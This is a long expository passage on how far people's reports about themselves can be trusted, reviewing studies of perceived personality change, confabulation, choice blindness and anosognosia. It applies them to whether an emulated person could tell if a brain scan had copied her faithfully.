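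Robins, Noftle and colleagues (2005), in *Do people know how their personality has changed?*, gave Big Five questionnaires to 290 students entering college and again four years later, when they also asked how much the students thought they had changed on each trait. The students tended to believe they had changed substantially. Correlations between believed and measured change ranged from 0.15 to 0.33, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Assuming bell-shaped scores, someone who knew only whether a student's believed change in a trait was above or below the median could guess whether the measured change was above or below its median and be right 55% to 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. These figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.2 to 1.5.

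The real correspondence between perceived and measured change may be somewhat better, because each questionnaire score contains random error, and subtracting one score from another combines the errors of both, which lowers any correlation with the difference. People may also judge some characteristics better than others. Chung, Robins and colleagues (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Self-Esteem During Emerging Adulthood*, followed 295 students through college and found a stronger relation for self-esteem, with a standardised coefficient of 0.56. Even so, 67% of the students said their self-esteem had risen and 12% said it had fallen, while the average gain was small. Someone who feels confident today may also infer that they have become more confident.

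*Self-Perceptions of Stability and Change in Personality at Midlife* (Herbst, McCrae and colleagues, 2000) comes closest to testing people's reports that they have stayed the same. The researchers followed up 2,242 middle-aged adults after six to nine years and asked whether their personality had changed over the past six years. Slightly more than half said they had stayed the same, 38.5% said they had changed a little, and 9% said they had changed a good deal. Each person's two personality profiles agreed about equally closely in all three groups. In this sample, a person's report of having stayed the same was therefore almost no evidence that their overall profile had stayed the same. The researchers concluded that people's perceptions of change cannot replace objective assessment.

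People may often judge how they have changed by applying a general belief about how people change, rather than by consulting a record of their past selves. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, a 2022 study, participants described changes across the lifespan in themselves and in people generally. Their descriptions of themselves matched the pattern found in long-term research for emotional stability, openness and two aspects of extraversion, but not for agreeableness or conscientiousness. The same was true of their descriptions of other people, as one would expect if both came from the same beliefs.

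People often believe that personality changes little. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants rated the Big Five personality traits as changing less than almost all the others. But in data on 166,971 people in four countries, average changes in these traits were comparable to, and often larger than, changes in life satisfaction, health or income. The survey was about people in general, but anyone who applied the same belief to themselves would be inclined to answer "the same" before trying to remember anything.

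People are not always biased towards thinking they have stayed the same. The college students believed they had changed a great deal, perhaps because people expect to grow up at that age. Chung and colleagues also describe a theory that people disparage their past selves to feel better about their present ones. By contrast, participants in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) on average underestimated how much their personality, values and performance had changed. An emulated person would also have expectations about what emulation does to people, and their self-report might reflect those expectations.

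"Measured change" has its own weakness, because the measurements are usually self-reports too. If the teacher completed a questionnaire before the scan, copying errors could not alter her earlier answers, and researchers could calculate the change by subtraction instead of relying on her own comparison. But she would still supply the present rating herself. If she had become short-tempered and her standard for patience had also dropped, she might tick "fairly patient" again and get the same score as before.

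One way to look for such errors is to ask an informant, a relative or friend who knows the person well, to rate the person's traits. Oltmanns, Jackson and Oltmanns (2019), in *Personality change*, studied 1,630 older adults and their informants over three rounds of questionnaires. The changes calculated from the older adults' repeated ratings of themselves agreed strongly with those calculated from their informants' ratings. When both looked back and said how the person had changed, they agreed only modestly, and the change one remembered had little relation to the change in the other's repeated ratings. Comparing ratings made at the time was therefore a better guide to change than memory, even an observer's memory.

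That result may not hold for everyone. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* found that college students and their informants agreed about the students' traits at the start, but their ratings of change did not correlate significantly on any of 17 measures. If real changes were small, random error could have hidden them. Friends and family may also see different sides of a student who has left home.

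None of these people had undergone anything like a copying error. Their changes were mostly modest and took years, and the teacher might recognise a sudden, large change in her temper much more easily. But the studies show that people without brain damage can also be poor judges of whether they have changed. A perfect emulation of a healthy person would have the same weakness.

### Feeling changed without having changed

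People who compare themselves with how they used to be can also perceive a change that has not happened. In depersonalisation, people feel unreal, as though they were robots or watching their own lives through glass. Brief episodes are common after exhaustion, panic or shock, and perhaps one or two people in a hundred have a lasting form. They typically know that the strangeness is a feeling and use "as if" when they describe it. Some have mild trouble with attention and short-term memory, but friends usually see the same person as before.

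If such a person says "I am not who I was", they are mostly wrong about their character, but they may be right about how life feels. Many describe their emotions as muted, and in some experiments their sweat responses to unpleasant pictures were weaker than other people's. In terms of the four parts, the comparison may be signalling a change that hasn't happened, or it may be correctly detecting that the person's present emotions are weaker. In the second case, the statement is false only if the listener takes it to mean that memory or character has gone.

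Waking up as an emulation could easily be enough of a shock to bring on an episode of depersonalisation. Even a faithful emulation might then say "I don't feel like myself", as the original would have after a bereavement. Asking what feels different would help here too. Someone with depersonalisation can often say little more than that everything is the same yet seems unreal, whereas an altered emulation might be able to name a friend she no longer likes or music that now bores her. The distinction is imperfect, since depersonalisation can mute emotions and so could also spoil music. The original's history would help as well. If the teacher felt unreal for a month after her husband died, and her emulation describes the same feeling in its first week, her daughter has less reason to blame the scan.

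## Confabulation, or sincere reports that are false

To confabulate is to give a false account sincerely, without knowing that it is false. People who confabulate lack the insight that most people with depersonalisation keep. The teacher's emulation is confabulating if she describes a holiday that never took place, or gives the wrong reason for having left the church choir, and believes what she says.

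Confabulation differs from lying because a liar knows the statement is false. Someone who guesses knows it is a guess and will usually admit it. Ordinary misremembering distorts part of a real event, as when a couple disagree about which month they moved house, while a confabulated story may have little connection with anything that happened at the time. The difference between these two is one of degree. A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite overwhelming evidence against it, and it often affects their other beliefs. A confabulated story more often comes up in answer to a question, and the patient may tell a different one an hour later. Some patients have both, and clinicians do not always agree on which is which.

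Neurologists first used "confabulation" for the false memories of people with brain damage. Psychologists later used it for the reasons that healthy people invent for their own choices. An emulation could have false memories if the scan missed synapses. Even a perfect emulation of a healthy person would invent reasons for its choices, because the original did.

### Choosing between identical stockings

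The best-known experiment on invented reasons is described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

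Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked why they made a choice, they judge what would plausibly lead someone to make it instead of remembering how they decided, and that this judgement feels to them like introspection. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for preferring a stocking, unlike its place on the table.

If people explain themselves with common-sense theories, as the proposal holds, outsiders who share those theories should give the same explanations without having made the choice. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on a job applicant. They varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant and then estimated how much each fact had influenced the ratings. Observers, who had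 not read the file, estimated how much such facts would influence them.

The readers' and observers' estimates agreed closely, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were right about what influences a judgement of intelligence, where common sense is a good guide. For the other three judgements (how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed), the readers' estimates had little or no relation to the real effects, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report doesn't show self-insight unless it is more accurate than an outsider's.

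Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. Shoppers might have suspected that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one cause among several, so someone who mentioned the knit could have been partly right. The researchers had also deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better at predicting the effects than the participants were at reporting them. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data with other statistical tests found clear signs that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

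*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, objects to the question that the shoppers had to answer. It argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. Introspection could reveal the process, but "Why did you choose this pair?" asks about the causes, and people answer it by reasoning and thinking back. On this view the stocking study does not show that introspection is untrustworthy. That may well be right, but the shoppers gave false reasons whether or not introspection produced them, and a daughter who asks her emulated mother why she left the choir is asking the same sort of question.

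### The boy who chose a shovel

Split-brain patients seemed to show where such reasons come from. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. An experimenter can therefore flash a picture to one side of such a patient's view without it reaching the hemisphere that controls speech.

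In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager, known as P.S., who had undergone split-brain surgery. They flashed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but when they asked him why he had chosen it, P.S. answered at once that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that makes sense of whatever the person does, whether or not it has the relevant information.

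The introduction to *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) describes how researchers then extended the idea from such patients to everyone. That is a large generalisation from one boy, P.S., whose years of epilepsy may have reorganised his brain. His right hemisphere was also unusually good with words and could even spell out answers with letter tiles.

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues also challenged the older view of two separated minds. They tested two other split-brain patients, who could report whether an object had appeared anywhere in their visual field, and roughly where, by speaking or with either hand. The patients could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Defenders of the older view reply that one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements that the other one starts. If some information about the snow did reach P.S.'s left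 hemisphere, nobody can be sure how much he was inventing. His answer would still be false, since it left out the snow.

The case bears on emulation because a scan could miss many synapses at the ends of long fibres. The circuits for speech might then receive little information about why the rest of the model had acted. The emulated teacher might push away a plate of fish for reasons that never reached those circuits, and explain that she had eaten a large lunch.

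### Swapped photographs and reversed opinions

The stocking study shows that the shoppers as a group were wrong about the effect of position, but it cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong, since some would have chosen the right-most pair anyway. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's work. By then, their group at Lund University in Sweden had found a way to identify individuals whose reports were false.

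Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the 15 choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when later reports that something had seemed wrong were included. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked quite different. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

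Some of the reasons people gave must have been inventions, because they mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others must have been left over from the real choice, such as praise for a smile when the swapped-in picture showed a solemn woman. Many were too vague to classify. Raters who did not know which choices the experimenter had swapped scored the reasons for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no difference between real and swapped choices. A confident tone was therefore about as likely with a false reason as with a true one, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The one faint clue was that participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of those reports.

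Choices between faces are trivial, so the Lund group next tested moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of e-mail. A slip of paper then came off the form without the participant seeing, which reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state ought to forbid surveillance now appeared to have agreed that it ought to permit it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

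Participants corrected between 44% and 50% of the reversals, depending on which kind of statement they had rated, and 69% of them left at least one uncorrected. More than half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. People with stronger opinions on a statement corrected more of the reversals, but nearly a third went uncorrected even among answers at the extreme ends of the scale. Participants who believed they had strong moral convictions in general corrected no more than anyone else.

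These experiments changed the record of a person's choice without changing the person. A similar situation would arise if copying distorted a stored memory but left the emulation's present feelings intact. Under the previous section's assumption, the teacher would then sense a mismatch and report that she had changed. Choice blindness suggests that she might instead accept the false record and defend it. If she falsely remembers always disliking her brother-in-law, she may find reasons for disliking him.

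### Did they really fail to notice?

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that other laboratories have repeated the choice blindness effect with many kinds of choice, and that people may even come to prefer the option they first rejected. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) found in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* that children and adolescents were no less prone to the effect when the choice concerned themselves. The dispute is over how to interpret a person's failure to notice the swap.

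Some participants may notice the swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that participants' pupils widened during swapped trials whether or not they mentioned the swap, and concluded that people detect the change but hesitate to report it. Wider pupils are fairly weak evidence of this, because the brain might respond to the mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that some participants keep quiet. In three experiments, participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Someone who trusts the experimenter may assume that the mistake is their own.

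An emulated person would be under similar pressure. If engineers she trusts tell her that the procedure went perfectly, and her family clearly hopes to hear the same from her, she might notice something odd about a memory and put it down to her own confusion. Her answers would be more useful if the interviewer had no stake in the result and told her beforehand that some copying errors were likely.

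People who fail to notice that their choice has been swapped do not always lose their original preference. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013), 62% of the responses from people who had missed a swap kept to the initial preference and 20% implied a substantial change. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues reported in 2013 that participants caught far more swaps if an interviewer had first helped them to relive, step by step, how they had made the choice. Gabriel Vogel observes in a thesis at Lund that very little is known about the mechanism behind these results. The experiments do establish that healthy people will sometimes explain, fluently and with apparent sincerity, a choice that they never made, but how often they do so outside the laboratory is unknown.

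### When people do know how they chose

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a general distrust of self-explanation. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, or pairs of films, with a table listing nine attributes of each option. Morris and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight they had given each attribute, such as the size of a home. They then asked participants to state the weights themselves.

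For homes, the average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one sample and 0.86 in another, and for films it was 0.57. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described their overall method, such as deciding on a single attribute; guessing would have been right one time in six. Morris and colleagues asked 147 specialists in decision-making to predict the correlation for homes, and the specialists' average prediction of 0.44 was too low.

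Participants also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The participants still did better, with correlations 27% to 78% higher than the observers'. They evidently knew something about their choices that an observer could not infer, although they might have drawn on memories of similar decisions as well as direct introspection.

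The setting helped them, since the table showed every relevant attribute and they had been told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The stocking shoppers had to explain a choice that depended on something they would never have thought of as a reason. Both results can be true, because people seem to know a good deal about the considerations they consciously weighed and much less about influences they never considered. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest. An emulated person's daughter would therefore learn very little from her mother's assurance that she has always known her own mind.

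### False memories after brain damage

Neurologists see stranger confabulations than a wrong reason for liking a photograph. These typically follow damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eye sockets, or to the basal forebrain behind it. A common cause is a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) on a small vessel in that area. Confabulation also occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from severe lack of vitamin B1, usually in heavy drinkers, and damages deeper structures connected to the same region.

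Clinicians separate provoked confabulations from spontaneous ones. Many people with poor memory give wrong answers when pressed, and so do healthy people when they try to recall a story in more detail than they remember. Spontaneous confabulators volunteer their stories and may act on them. The Swiss neurologist Armin Schnider describes a 58-year-old woman who insisted on leaving the hospital to feed her baby, although her child was by then more than thirty years old.

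An old explanation is that such patients fill gaps in their memory, perhaps out of embarrassment. Schnider's group tested this by asking patients about people and places that did not exist. If gap-filling were the cause, the spontaneous confabulators should have readily made up answers, but they were not especially inclined to do so.

A test of whether patients could tell if a memory belonged to the present set spontaneous confabulators apart. Patients watched a long series of pictures and said whenever one repeated. Some time later they saw the same pictures in a different order and had to report only repetitions within the second session. Spontaneous confabulators made many more false alarms in that session, because they accepted pictures that were familiar only from the first. Schnider proposes that the orbitofrontal region normally suppresses memories that are irrelevant to the present,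 and that without it an old memory feels current. The woman, for example, did once have a hungry baby at home. Other researchers think the fault lies in how patients search for memories and check what they find, so that they retrieve the wrong memory and accept it too readily. On both accounts, memory loss alone is not enough to make someone confabulate, and the patient must also have lost the ability to reject wrong memories.

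Damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can leave someone almost unable to form new memories, yet many patients with this injury seldom confabulate and instead say that they don't know.

Healthy people can also form false memories if someone alters their own testimony. For *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers showed 54 volunteers a four-minute film of a kidnapping and gave them a questionnaire about it. They secretly changed some of the answers, discussed the changed answers with the volunteers, and then tested their memory of the film again. Most people who had missed the changes later remembered the film as the changed answers described it. So an emulation could acquire false memories through conversation after the scan. For example, if the teacher's daughter reads her a diary entry that a cousin has misdated, the teacher may soon remember the event as happening on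 the wrong date.

### An emulation with missing memories

Suppose the teacher gave up the choir after a quarrel with the organist, and the scan missed the synapses that held the memory of the quarrel. When her daughter asks why she left, the emulation may say that the evening journey had become too tiring. This explanation would sound like any other, because reasons of this kind come from common knowledge about why people her age give things up. It would be unreliable as history, but it would also be unwise to treat the mistake as a sign of faulty copying, because the original might have told the same story to avoid thinking about the organist. Even an exact match with a reason she wrote down before the scan would be weak evidence of faithful emulation if a stranger would have guessed the same reason.

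Some of her explanations deserve more trust. Suppose she had compared dozens of holiday cottages over the years and knew that she cared about the garden and not the kitchen. She would then be in much the same position as the people choosing homes from a table, and better able than her daughter to say what mattered to her.

If errors in the emulation only erased memories, the emulated person would most likely resemble a patient with hippocampal damage, who admits to not remembering. She would probably confabulate freely only if the errors also impaired the circuits that reject irrelevant memories. This is a real possibility, because present-day models largely leave out neuromodulators such as acetylcholine, which the cortex gets mainly from the basal forebrain. A shortage of acetylcholine is a suspected but unconfirmed cause of confabulation in patients.

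If that happened, it could easily mislead her family, because confabulated memories are often real memories out of place. She might correctly name every child in her class of 1985, the headmaster and the colour of the corridor, and then look for her coat so that she won't be late for their lesson. Her answers about names and places would match the sealed ones. To detect the fault, someone would have to ask her when these things happened, or notice her getting ready for the lesson. An occasional "I don't remember" would be mildly reassuring, although the diary model could give the same answer.

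Her statements about the present, such as "My hand hurts" or "I'm glad you came", are more reliable. The shoppers in the stocking study were wrong about why they preferred a pair, but nobody doubted that they preferred it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves held that people know what they are sensing and attending to, and know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people agreed to a second round of painful electric shocks, some for a good reason and some for a poor one. Those with the poor reason learned faster during the shocks and had weaker skin responses, as though they had persuaded themselves that the shocks were milder. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. The experiment doesn't show whether their feelings changed without affecting their reports or whether learning speed and skin responses are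 poor guides to felt pain.

The comparison with the past in "I feel the same as before" is even more doubtful. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell asked people to write essays against their own opinions. People who believe they chose freely to write such an essay tend to shift towards the view they argued for, and these writers did. Bem and McConnell then asked them what they had thought a week earlier, when they filled in the first questionnaire. A comparison group remembered their old opinions accurately, but the essay writers, whose opinions had changed substantially, said they had held their new opinions all along.

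People who change their minds and sincerely say they held the new opinion all along are wrong about the past, but they may still report their current opinion as accurately as anyone else. If an emulated teacher remarks that people deserve a second chance, and that she has always said so, her daughter can reasonably believe that this is her mother's opinion today. To find out whether her mother always said so, the daughter should check her mother's old letters.

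## Anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own impairment

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own impairment, caused by brain damage or disease. For example, a woman whose left arm is paralysed after a stroke may tell her doctor that the arm works perfectly well, and repeat this while it lies motionless in front of her. People are usually more accurate about their present state than about their reasons or their past, but patients with anosognosia can be wrong about their present state too. This matters for emulation because a single injury can remove an ability and also leave the person unaware of the loss.

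### Unawareness, denial and indifference

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914 for two patients who did not seem to know that a stroke had paralysed the left side of their bodies (hemiplegia). *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) quotes the second patient's protest, "It is not as if I am paralyzed". Babinski considered whether such patients might be pretending and decided that they were not. He excluded people with dementia to rule out a general loss of intellect as the cause. Neurologists have since applied the word to people who are unaware of their blindness or their loss of language or memory.

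"Denial" can mean that a patient answers no when a doctor asks whether her arm is weak. It can also mean that she half knows the truth but keeps it out of her mind because it is unbearable. In the 1950s Weinstein and Kahn argued that anosognosia was denial in this second sense, a psychological defence. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before the illness and, according to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, found that those with anosognosia had more often coped with trouble by denying it.

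Most later evidence suggests that wishful thinking is not the main cause of anosognosia, although it may strengthen it in some people. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, note that people whose paralysis comes from damage outside the brain almost never show anosognosia, although they have just as much reason to be upset. Some patients deny one impairment and freely admit another. Stimulating the balance organs, for instance by running cold water into the ear, can briefly stop the denial, which would be odd if the patient were protecting herself from bad news. Among the stroke patients Vocat and colleagues examined, unawareness was unrelated to optimism or mood.

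Babinski also described patients who admit they are paralysed but do not seem to mind, an indifference he named anosodiaphoria. Their statements are correct, and only the expected distress is missing. An emulated person could be in a similar position. If the teacher calmly said that she no longer cared much for her grandchildren, her report would be accurate, and her calm would give her daughter a further reason to think that something had changed.

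### What patients say

Neurologists usually ask about paralysis in stages. They begin with a general question, such as why the patient is in hospital, then ask directly whether her left arm is weak. If she says it is not, they ask her to use it. A common four-point scale, devised by the Italian neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach, records the stage at which she admits the paralysis, if she ever does. Patients who admit it only after failing to move the arm, or not even then, count as having anosognosia.

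*The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) describes 29 such patients in New York, most of whom the researchers first saw within a few days of the stroke. An examiner held up a hand and said, "Grab my hand with your left hand", then asked, "Did you do it?" Nine patients (31%) said they had. Thirteen admitted they had not, and the other seven were silent or talked about something else. When the examiner asked 24 of them to lift both arms, 12 claimed to have done so. Six of these 12 also said the left hand was in the same position as the right.

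Few of the claims came with much detail. One woman said she had felt the limb move but could not tell whether that had been today or yesterday. Another patient, asked "You did?", answered "I will". Two of the nine withdrew their claim when the examiner challenged it. Nine of the 29 patients attended to or moved the right arm when the examiner asked about the left. Denying paralysis is therefore different from claiming a particular movement, since a patient may agree that her arm stayed still just now and still insist that nothing is wrong with it. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe patients who attributed the problem to a sprain, a fracture or a recent cold, much as the people in the confabulation studies gave plausible reasons for what they had done.

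In Anton's syndrome, patients blinded by damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain say they can see. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) reports on an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied any loss of vision and gave invented accounts of her surroundings. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could recognise things only by touch. He said he could see, but he did not blink when something moved towards his eyes, and he wrongly described the objects in front of him.

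*Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a 57-year-old man who twice had strokes on both sides of the visual cortex, five years apart. After the first, he could only tell light from dark, yet he did not deny his loss of sight until after the second. One patient cannot prove much, but his history suggests that someone can lose nearly all their sight and know it, and that losing this awareness takes further damage.

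### The missing mismatch signal

One explanation of anosognosia for paralysis starts from how people know that they have moved. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe the model that many researchers use in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain sends commands to the muscles and uses a copy of those commands to predict how the reach will feel and look. Circuits called a comparator then check the prediction against the signals from her arm and eyes. If the two agree, her experience of having reached for the cup comes mainly from the prediction. If somebody has grabbed her sleeve, the signals differ from the prediction, and the comparator produces an error signal that makes her aware that the reach failed.

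Healthy people often correct a slightly misdirected movement without noticing, and become aware of the error only when it passes some threshold. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that anosognosia is an extreme form of this unawareness, in which patients do not notice even a complete failure to move.

Researchers disagree about which part fails. The American neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients no longer form an intention to move the paralysed arm. Without an intention there is no prediction, so the comparator detects no mismatch when the arm stays still. Chris Frith and colleagues proposed instead that patients do form the intention and the prediction, but that the contradicting signals from the arm either never arrive or are not used. Annamaria Berti and colleagues argue that the comparator itself is damaged. On the last two accounts, the patient would have the normal experience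 of moving, which Heilman's account has trouble explaining.

Most evidence suggests that many patients do intend to move. In an early test of Heilman's idea, one patient's chest muscles, which normally contract on both sides when either hand squeezes, stayed slack when he tried to squeeze with his weak hand. But he may not have been fully paralysed, and two later patients showed muscle activity when they tried to use the paralysed arm. Jenkinson and colleagues also asked eight patients with anosognosia how they would grip a handle at various angles with the paralysed hand. They were right about 80% of the time, no worse than ten paralysed patients who knew they were paralysed.

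In *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) tested whether the intention to move produces the false experience of movement. They placed a lifelike rubber hand where four patients with anosognosia, and four equally paralysed patients without it, would take it for their own left hand. In some trials the patient tried to move the hand, in others they expected an experimenter to move it, and in others nobody was due to move it. Sometimes the rubber hand moved and sometimes it stayed still. After each trial the researchers asked, "Did your left hand move?"

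The patients with anosognosia tended to say that a motionless hand had moved if they had just tried to move it. When they had expected someone else to move it, they could see that it had not moved. The four patients without anosognosia never claimed that a still hand had moved. So the patients with anosognosia could see the hand and notice when an expectation was not met, but they made errors specifically when their own intention conflicted with what they saw. With four people in each group, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

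Brain scans provide evidence about where the comparator might be. *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control* (Berti, Pia and colleagues, 2005) mapped the injuries of people with right-hemisphere damage who persistently denied being paralysed. Denial was associated with damage to areas that help plan and carry out movement, particularly premotor areas 6 and 44 and motor area 4, and to the cortex that receives sensation from the body. The researchers inferred that the brain may monitor an ability with the same network that provides it.

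That inference supports the claim, made in the argument against the teacher's report, that copying errors may lie in the mechanisms that produce the report. If whatever makes her patient also tracks how patient she is, an error there could alter both her patience and her sense of it. Her intentions might mislead her too. Someone who means to be patient with a child may feel that she is being patient, and if no mismatch signal reaches her when she snaps at him, she will sincerely say that she kept her temper. This extends the theory well beyond arms, and no one has tested it for traits.

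The theory also fits the New York patients poorly. If their denial came from an illusion of movement, most of them should have claimed to move, and should have done so consistently. Only 31% claimed to have moved the left arm alone, and six of the ten who made any such claim and took the test again on another day answered differently. Four of the 15 patients who had come to admit their paralysis still claimed to have moved the arm. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* concludes that no single cause explains the condition, and suggests that a claim of movement may be a confabulation with no feeling of movement behind it. A faulty comparator also explains little about why patients keep denying their paralysis between attempts to move. A patient who fell yesterday while trying to walk has had plenty of evidence since then that she can't, so some further fault must explain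 why she still believes she can.

### Beliefs that do not update

That further fault may lie in how patients revise their beliefs about themselves. In the largest study to support this, *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (2019), Pacella, Foulon and colleagues compared scans of 174 people with strokes in the right hemisphere and a paralysed left arm. Of these, 95 had anosognosia and 79 were fully aware of the paralysis. For each patient, they drew the damaged area on a standard brain and estimated which long bundles of nerve fibres it would have cut. They then looked for damage associated with anosognosia after allowing for age, education, the size of the injury, the time since the stroke, the severity of the paralysis, memory, and neglect, a tendency to ignore things on one side.

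Unawareness was associated with damage and disconnection in three systems. Pacella and colleagues give each a different role in noticing a failure and learning from it. A loop that prepares movements registers that the arm did not move when the patient tried to lift it. An attention network marks the failure as important. The limbic system, which deals with emotion and memory, connects the failure to the patient's picture of herself, so that "my arm did not move just now" becomes "I can't use my left arm". If damage disrupts these steps together, the failure doesn't change the beliefs she held before the stroke.

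Pacella and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for whole statistical models. Their baseline model predicted anosognosia from the patients' ages, symptoms and other clinical details. Adding the disconnection of any one of four fibre tracts made the data between about 180 and 570 times more probable. Adding damage to any one of three areas of grey matter, where the cell bodies lie, made the data only one to three times more probable. The best model included all four tracts and all three areas.

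The results call for caution because the researchers used data from typical brains to estimate which fibres each stroke had cut, instead of imaging the fibres in each patient. Also, 85% of the scans were CT, which shows less detail than MRI. The researchers studied only right-sided strokes and left out people with partial awareness, so the contrast between the groups may be sharper than it would be on an ordinary ward.

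Vocat and colleagues found separate support for the idea that several faults combine to cause anosognosia. Three days after the stroke, 14 of the 18 patients with both severe neglect and a severe loss of the sense of where their limbs were had anosognosia, compared with 8 of the 16 with one of these problems and 2 of the 14 with neither. But eight patients with the worst possible score for limb position knew that they were paralysed. An older theory by the neurologist David Levine explains why extra problems matter. He argued that people do not directly feel the absence of movement or sensation. They have to infer it from observing themselves, and may fail to if they observe or reason poorly.

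This account may bear on emulation more than the comparator theory does, because people revise their beliefs about their character as well as about their arms. When an emulation starts running, all its beliefs about its own character are ones the original formed about herself. The teacher's belief that she is patient and fond of children would be a correct memory of her original's character. To find out that she had become impatient, she would have to notice her own conduct, treat it as important and change that belief. If copying had disrupted those steps, she could go on describing her original's character as her own for as long as the fault lasted.

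### How often it happens, and how it fades

Anosognosia for paralysis usually fades. Vocat and colleagues examined patients with a weak or paralysed left arm up to three times and recorded at what stage of questioning the patients acknowledged the impairment.

| Time since stroke | Patients examined | Did not mention the arm when asked a general question | Still denied the weakness when asked about the arm |
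|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 50 | 50% | 32% |
| About 1 week | 44 | 43% | 18% |
| About 6 months | 19 | 11% | 5% |

The last figure represents a single patient, and only 14 people took part all three times. Unawareness may be even more common in the first hours. When asked how their stroke began, only 35% of patients gave an adequate account. Many recalled feeling calm, although faulty memory could explain some of that. In the New York study, 15 of the 22 patients examined again acknowledged their paralysis within a week. Estimates vary with timing and definition, and *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives a lower range of 10% to 18% for recent strokes that weaken one side of the body.

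These figures give a rough estimate of how much a self-report is worth as evidence when brain damage may have affected the person giving it. Suppose everyone with a healthy arm says it is fine. Three days after a stroke, that answer is about three times as likely from someone with a healthy arm as from someone with a weak one. After six months, one of the 14 patients who were still weak denied it, so the ratio is about 14, though with so few patients the true figure could be very different. Both ratios make the self-report much stronger evidence than the teacher's report in the illustrative example, where the ratio was 1.19.

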